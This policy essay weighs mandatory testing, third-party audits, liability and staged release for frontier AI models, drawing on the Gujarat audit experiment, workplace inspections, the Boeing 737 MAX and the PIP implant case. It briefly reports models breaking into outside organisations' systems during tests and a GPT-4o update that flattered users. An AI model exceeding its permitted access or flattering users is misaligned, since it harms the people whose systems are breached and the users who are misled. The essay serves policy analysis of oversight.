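The EU has begun to collect data on security failures in use. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains the reporting duties that the Cyber Resilience Act has imposed since 11 September 2026 on manufacturers of software and other products with digital elements. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send an initial assessment within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents.

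There seem to be no public figures yet on how many reports have come in, so the Act does not yet provide evidence on whether such rules make products more secure. It may do so later, because the rest of the Act applies only from December 2027 (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*), which gives researchers about 15 months of reports from before the main requirements. When they compare these with later reports, they will need to allow for changes in use, manufacturers getting used to reporting, and attackers using AI to find more flaws. But the reports cover flaws that attackers have used, which is closer to what buyers care about than whether the manufacturer's paperwork was in order.

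## Does it matter who does the testing?

Frontier developers will choose and pay the auditors that Illinois requires, as online shops do with the companies that scan them for security faults. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported polluting factories as clean. When somebody else assigned and paid the auditors, false reports fell by about 80 per cent and the factories polluted less. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI.

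### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Knowledge | Access | Incentive | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best | Complete | Wants to release the model | Largest, but testing competes with other work |
| An auditor the developer chooses and pays | Varies by firm | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Wants the developer to hire it again | Small, because the profession is new |
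| An auditor somebody else assigns and pays | Varies by firm | Needs a legal right to it | Gains little from a kind report | The same small pool |
| A government institute | Strong on weapons and classified intelligence, weaker on the newest AI methods | Mostly voluntary in the US and UK; the EU's AI Office can demand it | Has nothing to sell, but can grow too close to a company | Depends on its budget and staff |

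No tester is best in every respect. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes the central trade-off: a company's own auditors may have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may lack important data.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has made highly polluting plants hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some of the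 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. They took 473 plants, picked about half at random, and changed four things for those plants over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
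- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of those plants. For soot and dust from boilers, the ordinary auditors had reported that 7 per cent of readings were above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

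Under the new system, that figure fell to about 5 per cent. Better auditors joining the scheme can't fully explain the drop, because 15 firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them.

The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated fall also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations.

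Honest reports probably mattered because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limits, and those plants cut their pollution most. An honest audit of an AI developer may change little if no official is ready to act on it.

Duflo and colleagues changed all the parts of their reform at once, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, and software now picks the auditor so that neither the plant nor an official can.

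### Random safety inspections

Government inspectors can also reduce harm, though perhaps not by much. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of those workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs.

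Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers counted insurance claims rather than the injuries in employers' own logs because inspectors often make companies keep better records. An inspection can therefore appear to cause injuries when it only causes companies to record more of them. Regulators who judge AI testing by developers' incident reports could make the same mistake.

A larger study by the same researchers found a weaker effect. It covered 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces in the United States, some of which the federal agency had picked for inspection by lottery. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, being picked reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time. The agency later inspected about a quarter of the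 workplaces that the lottery had not picked, which may have hidden part of the effect. Even so, the benefit of an inspection is probably closer to this estimate than to California's.

Both studies compare inspection with no inspection, so they provide less evidence than the Gujarat experiment about who should inspect. The Gujarat researchers also studied extra visits by government inspectors. In their grant report, reproduced by Grantome, they described the gains as costly because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

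### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on its behalf. These "authorized representatives" know the aircraft well and can see almost everything, but they depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and careers.

In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a new flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down. It could act without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one of the plane's two sensors measuring the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. On 28 October 2018, a false reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut its power, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warning messages in the maintenance log, but not that the crew had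 used the switches.

The next day, with a different crew, MCAS pushed the same plane's nose down more than 20 times. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Its staff had worried years earlier that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. The FAA agreed to leave it out, but the officials who decided on training did not know that Boeing had since changed MCAS to operate at low speeds. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

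Congressional investigators partly blamed the delegation system. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) listed "inherent conflicts of interest" among Boeing's authorized representatives in its preliminary findings. The committee also found that Boeing kept crucial information about MCAS from its customers, pilots and the FAA, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

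*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Democratic staff wrote it, so it represents one party's view. It blames the FAA as well as Boeing, and describes "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the company it supervises. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed the fault, yet it let the planes keep flying. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules, which would mean that the rules allowed a dangerous aircraft into service.

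Developers do most frontier AI testing themselves, and regulators will rely mostly on what developers tell them. The MAX case suggests that a regulator needs some staff who can investigate independently, and that a company's testers need a way to report directly to the regulator.

### The certifier that didn't test the implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap, undeclared industrial silicone. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries may have received the implants, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*. European law required a certificate from a "notified body", a private firm that governments authorise and manufacturers pay. According to a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court, PIP asked the German firm TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system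 and the implants' design file.

TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's breast implant factory every year. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV says its legal role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants. PIP gave the auditors extensive paperwork for the approved gel and hid evidence of the unapproved one.

TÜV might still have exposed the fraud by comparing how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it made. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that a French appeal court found TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the two.

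The first warning came from implants already in use. According to Afssaps' *PIP Silicone Gel Pre-filled Implants* (2011), the French regulator noticed a rise in reported ruptures in late 2009 and inspected the factory in March 2010. Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet add in *The great French breast implant scandal* (2012) that the inspectors were acting on a tip and found six discarded containers of industrial silicone.

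Public officials had also missed the fraud for years. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reports that a defence lawyer at the trial asked an inspector why the state had visited the factory only twice between 2001 and 2010. The inspector replied that there had been no warning signs after 2001, and admitted that he might not have found the silicone without certain photographs. An independent inspector who rarely visits and doesn't know where to look may do no better than a certifier the company pays.

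The courts have spent years deciding how hard TÜV should have looked:

- In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records.
- In 2018 the Cour de cassation nevertheless faulted TÜV for not reviewing PIP's raw-material records, according to Jones Day (2019).
- In 2021 an appeal court upheld TÜV's liability in a case with 13,456 accepted claimants, as the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced.
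- In 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned all or part of several appeal rulings and sent the case to another court. TÜV stressed that the dispute was continuing, while Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the judges had definitively confirmed its liability.
- In 2024 the same court ruled that the certifier could be liable, because it should have made unannounced inspections or followed up warning signs, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

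The criminal courts, meanwhile, treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. A law on AI audits could avoid some of this confusion by specifying when an auditor must verify the developer's documents, for instance by comparing a summary of test results with the original logs.

### How the Illinois audit compares with Gujarat

The yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 resembles the Gujarat system that failed more than the one that replaced it.

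| In Gujarat's reformed system | In Illinois |
|---|---|
| Researchers, and later software, assigned the auditor at random | The developer chooses the auditor |
| The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool | The developer pays, but the fee can't depend on the result |
| A second team repeated a random sample of the measurements | No equivalent |
| Accurate auditors earned more | No equivalent |
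| The regulator received the reports | The developer must give the audit report to the state |

Cooley, a law firm, lists giving the report to the state and publishing a redacted version as separate items. This suggests that officials will see more than the public, although the law may not explicitly entitle them to an unredacted copy. The rule also requires auditors to have suitable expertise and none of the conflicts of interest it specifies. Gujarat's old system also required expertise, but its auditors still filed false reports.

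Fixing the fee removes an auditor's most direct incentive to please the developer, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can still hire a different firm next year. There are only about five frontier developers, so an auditor that loses one client could lose a fifth of the market. Fear of embarrassment may make auditors stricter, since journalists will notice if an auditor clears a famous company shortly before a disaster, but nobody yet knows whether that fear will outweigh the fear of losing a client.

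The state could keep a list of approved auditors, assign them at random, collect the fees itself and have a second firm repeat a few of the checks. But random assignment needs enough firms to choose from. Gujarat's experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. It may be hard to find even five that understand frontier models and don't already work for the developers.

Better incentives would also help less in Illinois than in Gujarat, where auditors measured pollution against a legal limit. The Illinois auditor will mainly compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own safety framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that some frameworks contain promises a company can't break, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". On that promise, even an honest auditor would have to pass a developer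 that consulted no outside experts.

### How much access, and for how long?

How much an outside tester can learn depends on what the developer provides. Access to a version of the model without safeguards lets the tester measure dangerous abilities that filters would otherwise hide. If the developer also shares its development records, the tester can check whether the company ran a test several times and reported only the best result.

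Some evaluators have had at least partial access of both kinds, but METR had to review one part of an Anthropic risk report using only the report itself. In each case the developer agreed to the terms, so it could have offered less.

Testing time also varies, from several months for the British institute's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards to 22 days for SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's work still led to an important fix, so short tests can be useful. But they are more likely to catch faults that are quick to find, and the American institute might have dismissed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent if it had stopped early.

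### Can a government institute keep up?

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the US government's testing body, CAISI, evaluate every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that such a requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to test on time.

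Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and a proper evaluation takes one team a month. That makes 20 team-months of work. An institute with one team would miss the deadline for at least eight models, and those models would go out without a full test. Two teams could cope if releases were evenly spaced, but not if three developers released models in the same week. (These numbers are invented.)

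Without the deadline, the shortage of staff would make developers wait in a queue. That would give them a reason to support a bigger budget for the institute, but also to press it for quick approvals.

Khan suggests that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry. The government has classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons specialists, but it still lacks guaranteed access to the models, the newest testing methods and enough people who understand them. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its methods together with the developers, which would fill the gap quickly. But Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with.

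Eight days after OpenAI made its proposal, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse a release. The FAA had that power over the 737 MAX, but it relied on Boeing for much of what it knew about the plane.

### Objections to outside testing

One objection to outside testing is that it makes leaks and accidents more likely. Each organisation that receives a model without safeguards is another place somebody could steal it from. All three incidents that Anthropic first found in its records happened in tests involving the same outside partner. Developers can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the model on their own servers, and Illinois lets them make auditors read sensitive documents on the premises. Testing in-house doesn't remove the risk of accidents, since OpenAI was running its own test when its models broke into Hugging Face.

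Industry groups that opposed the Illinois law, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, argued that it was too early to require audits because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU centre replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for the missing skills. It also calls the audit modest, because checking whether a company kept its promises doesn't require agreement on what makes a model safe. This answers the objection, but it also means passing the audit is weak evidence of safety.

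In early work on methods, Kim and colleagues built a set of interview questions, a scale for rating a system and its development, and a report template. They tried these on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the result. The method revealed problems specific to each system. But both systems are much simpler than a frontier model, and the researchers did not test whether a better development process leads to better outcomes.

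Khan worries that Congress could cancel the state laws before CAISI has methods to replace them, which would leave developers with fewer working rules than they have now.

Companies also fear delay and expense. Levine and colleagues found no sign that random inspections reduced employment, payroll or sales, although their estimate for sales was imprecise and fits anything from an 8 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise. Those inspections took place while the businesses were running, so nobody had to wait for permission to open. Similarly, an AI regulator could choose released models at random and repeat some of the developer's tests, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Developers would then have a reason to report their results accurately without having to wait for an outside tester before every release.

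## When is required testing worth its cost, and what can liability or monitoring do instead?

Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault that would do $500 million of harm. A test costs $5 million and finds the fault 60 per cent of the time. It also gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound models, causing a delay that costs $50 million each time. If repairs are free, the test saves an average of $30 million (0.1 × 0.6 × 500) and costs an average of $7.25 million (5 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 50). If it found the fault only 10 per cent of the time, it would save an average of $5 million, which is less than it costs.

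These figures are invented, and nobody knows most of the real ones. With the other numbers unchanged, the test pays for itself if it finds at least 14.5 per cent of faults. But if the chance of a fault is only 2 per cent, even the better test costs $7.45 million and saves only $6 million, so a law requiring it for every model would waste money on the safest ones.

Delay can cost more than the test. If every developer had to wait for a busy government laboratory, and each wait cost $50 million, the test would cost at least $55 million including the delay and still save only $30 million.

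### When would a developer run the test anyway?

A developer pays for the test and any delay, but it may bear only part of the harm, through lost customers, damage to its reputation and lawsuits. In the example, a developer that expects to bear more than about 24 per cent of the harm (7.25 ÷ 30) will run the better test anyway, so a law requiring it would add nothing. If the developer expects to bear only 10 per cent, the test is worth $3 million to it, less than the $7.25 million cost, so it skips the test. A law requiring the test would then prevent a loss of $22.75 million to society as a whole.

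Developers already have a reason to test for some faults, because they could lose customers over them. For example, an airline whose chatbot keeps paying wrong refunds can switch to another developer's model. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease are mostly not the developer's customers, so they can't respond by switching. This is a good argument for laws that concentrate on extreme risks, even though some of those harms are so rare that testing can't rule them out.

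### Lawsuits or rules?

Liability makes developers bear more of the harm they cause by requiring them to compensate the people harmed. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

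Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the first three into a formal comparison. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society is best off when the company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But if the company has assets *y* and victims sue with probability *q*, it will instead minimise:

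*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

A developer that is liable for harm can't pay out more than it owns, and it pays nothing if nobody sues. It will therefore take too little care if the harm exceeds its assets or if it is not certain to be sued.

Suppose the developer in the opening example has assets of $200 million, and there is a 50 per cent chance that victims sue. If the fault causes harm, the developer expects to pay $100 million, or 20 per cent of the total harm, which is just too little to make it run the test. If victims were certain to sue, it would expect to pay 40 per cent and would run the test without being required to.

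Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model, where the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is and so sets one standard suited to the average. Companies with safer products then spend too much on care, and those with more dangerous products spend too little. Regulation does better than liability if the companies pose similar risks, couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. In many other cases it is best to use both. The standard can then be lower than without liability, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies do more than the minimum.

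Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something companies don't about the risk. Governments may be in this position with biological weapons, since they have classified intelligence. A developer that underestimates the danger will take too little care even if it expects to pay for all the harm.

Liability for AI looks weakest when harms are very small or very large. A passenger who loses $50 over a wrong refund will rarely sue, and no developer could pay for a pandemic. Liability should work better for harms in between, if victims can trace them to a model, but often they can't. The organisations that Anthropic contacted after its models broke into their systems hadn't noticed anything, so they could not have sued without being told.

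In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer supports requiring developers to notify another organisation promptly in writing if their model gets past that organisation's security during development or testing and reaches its protected systems or confidential information. This would make lawsuits more likely, and so give developers a stronger reason to contain their tests.

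### Combining tests with liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) analyses a developer choosing how novel to make an AI product. More novel products are more useful, but their harm to the public is harder to predict. Suppose a product brings a total benefit of 100, all of which the developer captures in its price, and harms 100 people equally, including the developer. Society gains only if the harm to each person is below 1. The developer considers only the harm to itself, so it would release the product even if each person suffered harm of 99.

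Guerreiro and colleagues compare several remedies. In the table, "right" means that the developer or regulator makes the choice that is best for society.

| Remedy | How novel a product to build | Whether to try it on a small group first | Whether to release it widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator must approve each release | Too novel | Right | Right |
| The developer pays for all harm | Right | Right | Right |
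| The developer pays for harm, up to its revenue | Too novel | Sometimes wrong | Right |
| Payment up to revenue, plus a compulsory trial | Right, if a trial is worthwhile | Right, if a trial is worthwhile | Right |

Approval alone fails because a developer that doesn't pay for the harm takes too much risk when it designs the product. A cap on what the developer pays causes a similar problem, because the developer ignores any possible harm above the cap. Once everyone knows how harmful the product is, the cap matters less, since a very harmful product would cost the developer all its revenue.

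The compulsory trial amounts to a staged release, because real users try the product and the regulator measures the effects on everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial on even a tiny group reveals the harm exactly. That may be nearly true of a chatbot that flatters its users, but a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses would probably not show up in a trial of 1,000, so the case for this combination is stronger for common harms than for rare ones.

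Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, consider evidence that keeps arriving after release. The best policy for society sets three cut-offs for confidence in the product. Before release, the company abandons the product if confidence falls below the lowest cut-off and releases it if confidence rises above the highest. After release, it withdraws the product if confidence falls below the middle one. A product can stay on sale with evidence that would have been too weak to launch it, because in this analysis withdrawal is final and staying on sale produces more evidence.

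The right amount of liability depends on how much the product benefits people other than the company. A company that receives nearly all the benefit should pay for all the harm. But full liability may discourage companies from developing products that bring large benefits to others, such as vaccines. Henry and colleagues conclude that regulators should approve such products more readily and protect the companies from lawsuits.

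They describe aircraft as an intermediate case, combining fairly lenient certification with a serious threat of liability. Tests of the Boeing 737 MAX took less than two years, while a drug takes 12 years on average to go from early testing to approval. But the threat of liability did not stop Boeing from selling an aircraft with a fatal design fault.

General-purpose AI is hard to place on this scale because the same model might speed up medical research and help someone carry out a cyberattack. It is therefore difficult to decide whether passing every required test should protect a developer from lawsuits. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) argues that complying with a federal law should not give developers immunity under state law. Shavell's analysis supports that position where required tests are only a minimum, because the threat of lawsuits gives the riskiest developers a reason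 to do more.

Penalties can also discourage a company from looking for harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, consider a regulator that can investigate only after release and can fine a company only with proof of harm. If the regulator would allow the product when it lacks proof, a company that looks for harm early gains nothing and may give the regulator grounds for a fine. If the regulator would ban the product unless it had more information, the company might want to investigate, unless the fine would take all its profit. One solution in their analysis is to let the regulator ban some products without proof of harm.

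A duty to test is more direct because the developer can't choose not to test, though it can still test carelessly. Figueroa and colleagues also assume that nobody can easily change a harmful product. But an AI developer can often retrain a model or add a filter, so it has more to gain from finding a fault early.

### Staged release, incident reports and recalls

Testing a model before release may be worth much less if the developer can release it gradually. Suppose the developer in the opening example first gives the model to a small group, whose use accounts for 5 per cent of the possible harm. If monitoring detects the fault 80 per cent of the time, and the developer then fixes it before anyone else gets the model, expected harm falls from $50 million to $12 million. Running the test first would now save only another $7.2 million, slightly less than the $7.25 million it costs.

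This calculation ignores the cost of monitoring and assumes that harm builds up gradually, as it does with wrong refunds. If one early user could cause the whole $500 million of harm in a single attack, monitoring might not reveal the attack until the harm was done. A developer can reduce that risk by choosing the first users carefully, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Staged release can also find faults that don't exist before release, such as the misdirected requests to Claude's servers, but only if someone measures the right thing. OpenAI gave the flattering GPT-4o update to a small group first, but the group liked it, so the trial didn't reveal the problem.

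Incident reports help other developers and regulators learn from a failure, but only if somebody notices it. A House bill described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) would make developers report dangerous capabilities as well, which could give a warning before anyone is hurt.

A developer can easily recall a model that runs on its own servers. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update without retrieving anything from users. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A recall can limit further harm, but it can't undo an attack or return stolen data.

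Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall the model. Anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and run it where the developer can't see. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open models, accepts that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

| Measure | What it can do | Does it work for published weights? |
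|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Find faults before users meet them | Yes, and it matters more |
| Staged release | Find faults that appear in real use while few people have the model | Only if the developer first offers the model on its own servers |
| Incident reporting | Spread the lessons of a failure | Partly; the developer may never hear of the failure |
| Recall | Limit the harm once someone finds a fault | No |
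| Liability | Give the developer a reason to take care | Less well, if someone else modified the model |

If the developer in the example published the weights at once, it would lose the benefit of staging, and the test would again save about $30 million. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study a similar choice in competition policy. A regulator learns more about an activity once it is under way, but undoing it then is costly, as when two merged companies have to be separated.

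A developer of an open model can still offer it on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. That would expose many everyday faults, but it wouldn't show what people can do with the model after removing its safeguards. Testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves to find that out.

### What does compliance cost?

Besides paying for the tests, developers spend staff time on documents and audits, and may lose sales if testing delays a release. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, a delay of 22 days, as long as SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, would cost $110 million in revenue. SecureBio's test probably cost OpenAI much less than that, since OpenAI could do other work on the model at the same time.

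Delaying or blocking a useful model also harms users, as Peltzman argued about drugs. The clearest recent example in AI is the June export control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, reports that Anthropic had to withdraw both models worldwide and Fable 5 did not return until early July. A British lawmaker said that hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight. Officials also pressed OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners.

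No testing law caused these interruptions. Smith, Microsoft's president, argued that the government was right to act on a cybersecurity risk but had only an export control to use. He added that businesses can't plan without clear rules. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic faced two different processes within weeks, with no published standard for either. A law with clear tests and deadlines might therefore make access more dependable, but a government with formal power to block models might also block them more often.

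Testing and reporting have fixed costs, which take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. A cost of $10 million a year, for example, would be 2 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one earning $20 billion. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, warns that a patchwork of state laws would divert developers' resources from safety, especially at start-ups.

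This is a reasonable argument for consistent laws, but a weaker one against the current state laws, because their heavier duties apply only to large developers. Anthropic's proposed federal rules would also exempt most small companies. They would cover a developer only if it makes models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

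CSIS found that the state laws mostly mirror what the industry was already doing. They therefore probably add little cost for the leading developers, but they may also add little testing.

### What do developers, campaigners and governments want?

By late 2026 the largest American developers were asking for compulsory testing. They disagreed more about what should happen when a model fails.

OpenAI wants national rules for the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable models. These would include common tests, independent assessment and incident reports. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that they would also require an alignment evaluation of every model before deployment. The company's best argument is that testing can prevent harm that holding someone accountable afterwards can't undo. It also argues that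 federal experts have access to classified information that the states lack.

Critics question both OpenAI's motives and its plan. Stanciuc warns that companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind, and a large developer can meet demanding rules more easily than a small rival. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who raised similar doubts after OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law in August. In an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan argues that OpenAI's plan reads as a list of duties, but the steps have to happen in order, and the most important ones depend on groundwork the plan doesn't mention.

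Anthropic wants a government agency to be able to fine developers, stop them from deploying more models and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, the agency might have to act through the courts, or only on listed violations such as a missing evaluation or an outside finding of significant catastrophic risk. The company argues that publishing test results isn't enough if nobody can act on them. Quartz (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which have binding safety rules because they can cause mass harm. The comparison supports having rules, but those products, unlike a general-purpose model, have a defined use.

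In a letter, supporters of open models, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that many outside researchers can find faults in an open model. An airline would also benefit from running its own copy of an open model, since no developer could change it without notice and no government order could suddenly shut it off. But when outsiders find a fault in an open model, nobody can make every user install the fix.

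In September Lehane argued that safety rules for frontier models should not become a way to restrict open models, mainly because most open models don't compete at the frontier. But he also expects open models to come closer to today's frontier, and his argument will weaken as that happens.

*AI Licensing for a Better Future*, by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, proposes that no advanced AI system be deployed unless its developer can show that it is safe and reliable and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This proposal is most persuasive for irreversible harms. It is also very demanding, because tests can't rule out rare failures, so officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

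Some on the American right also support mandatory testing. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes a letter in which Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and others ask Trump to order safety tests before release. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

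State and federal lawmakers disagree about who should make the rules. State legislators called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). A House draft would override state laws for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers. The best argument for a federal law is consistency, but states can respond sooner when Congress does nothing.

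The Trump administration has kept testing voluntary. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that in October the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a federal role in testing. A month earlier, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

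That bill would also create a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). No victim would have to sue, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of liability, and the steps required could depend on how dangerous the model is. But officials would need to know enough about testing to recognise when a developer had done too little.
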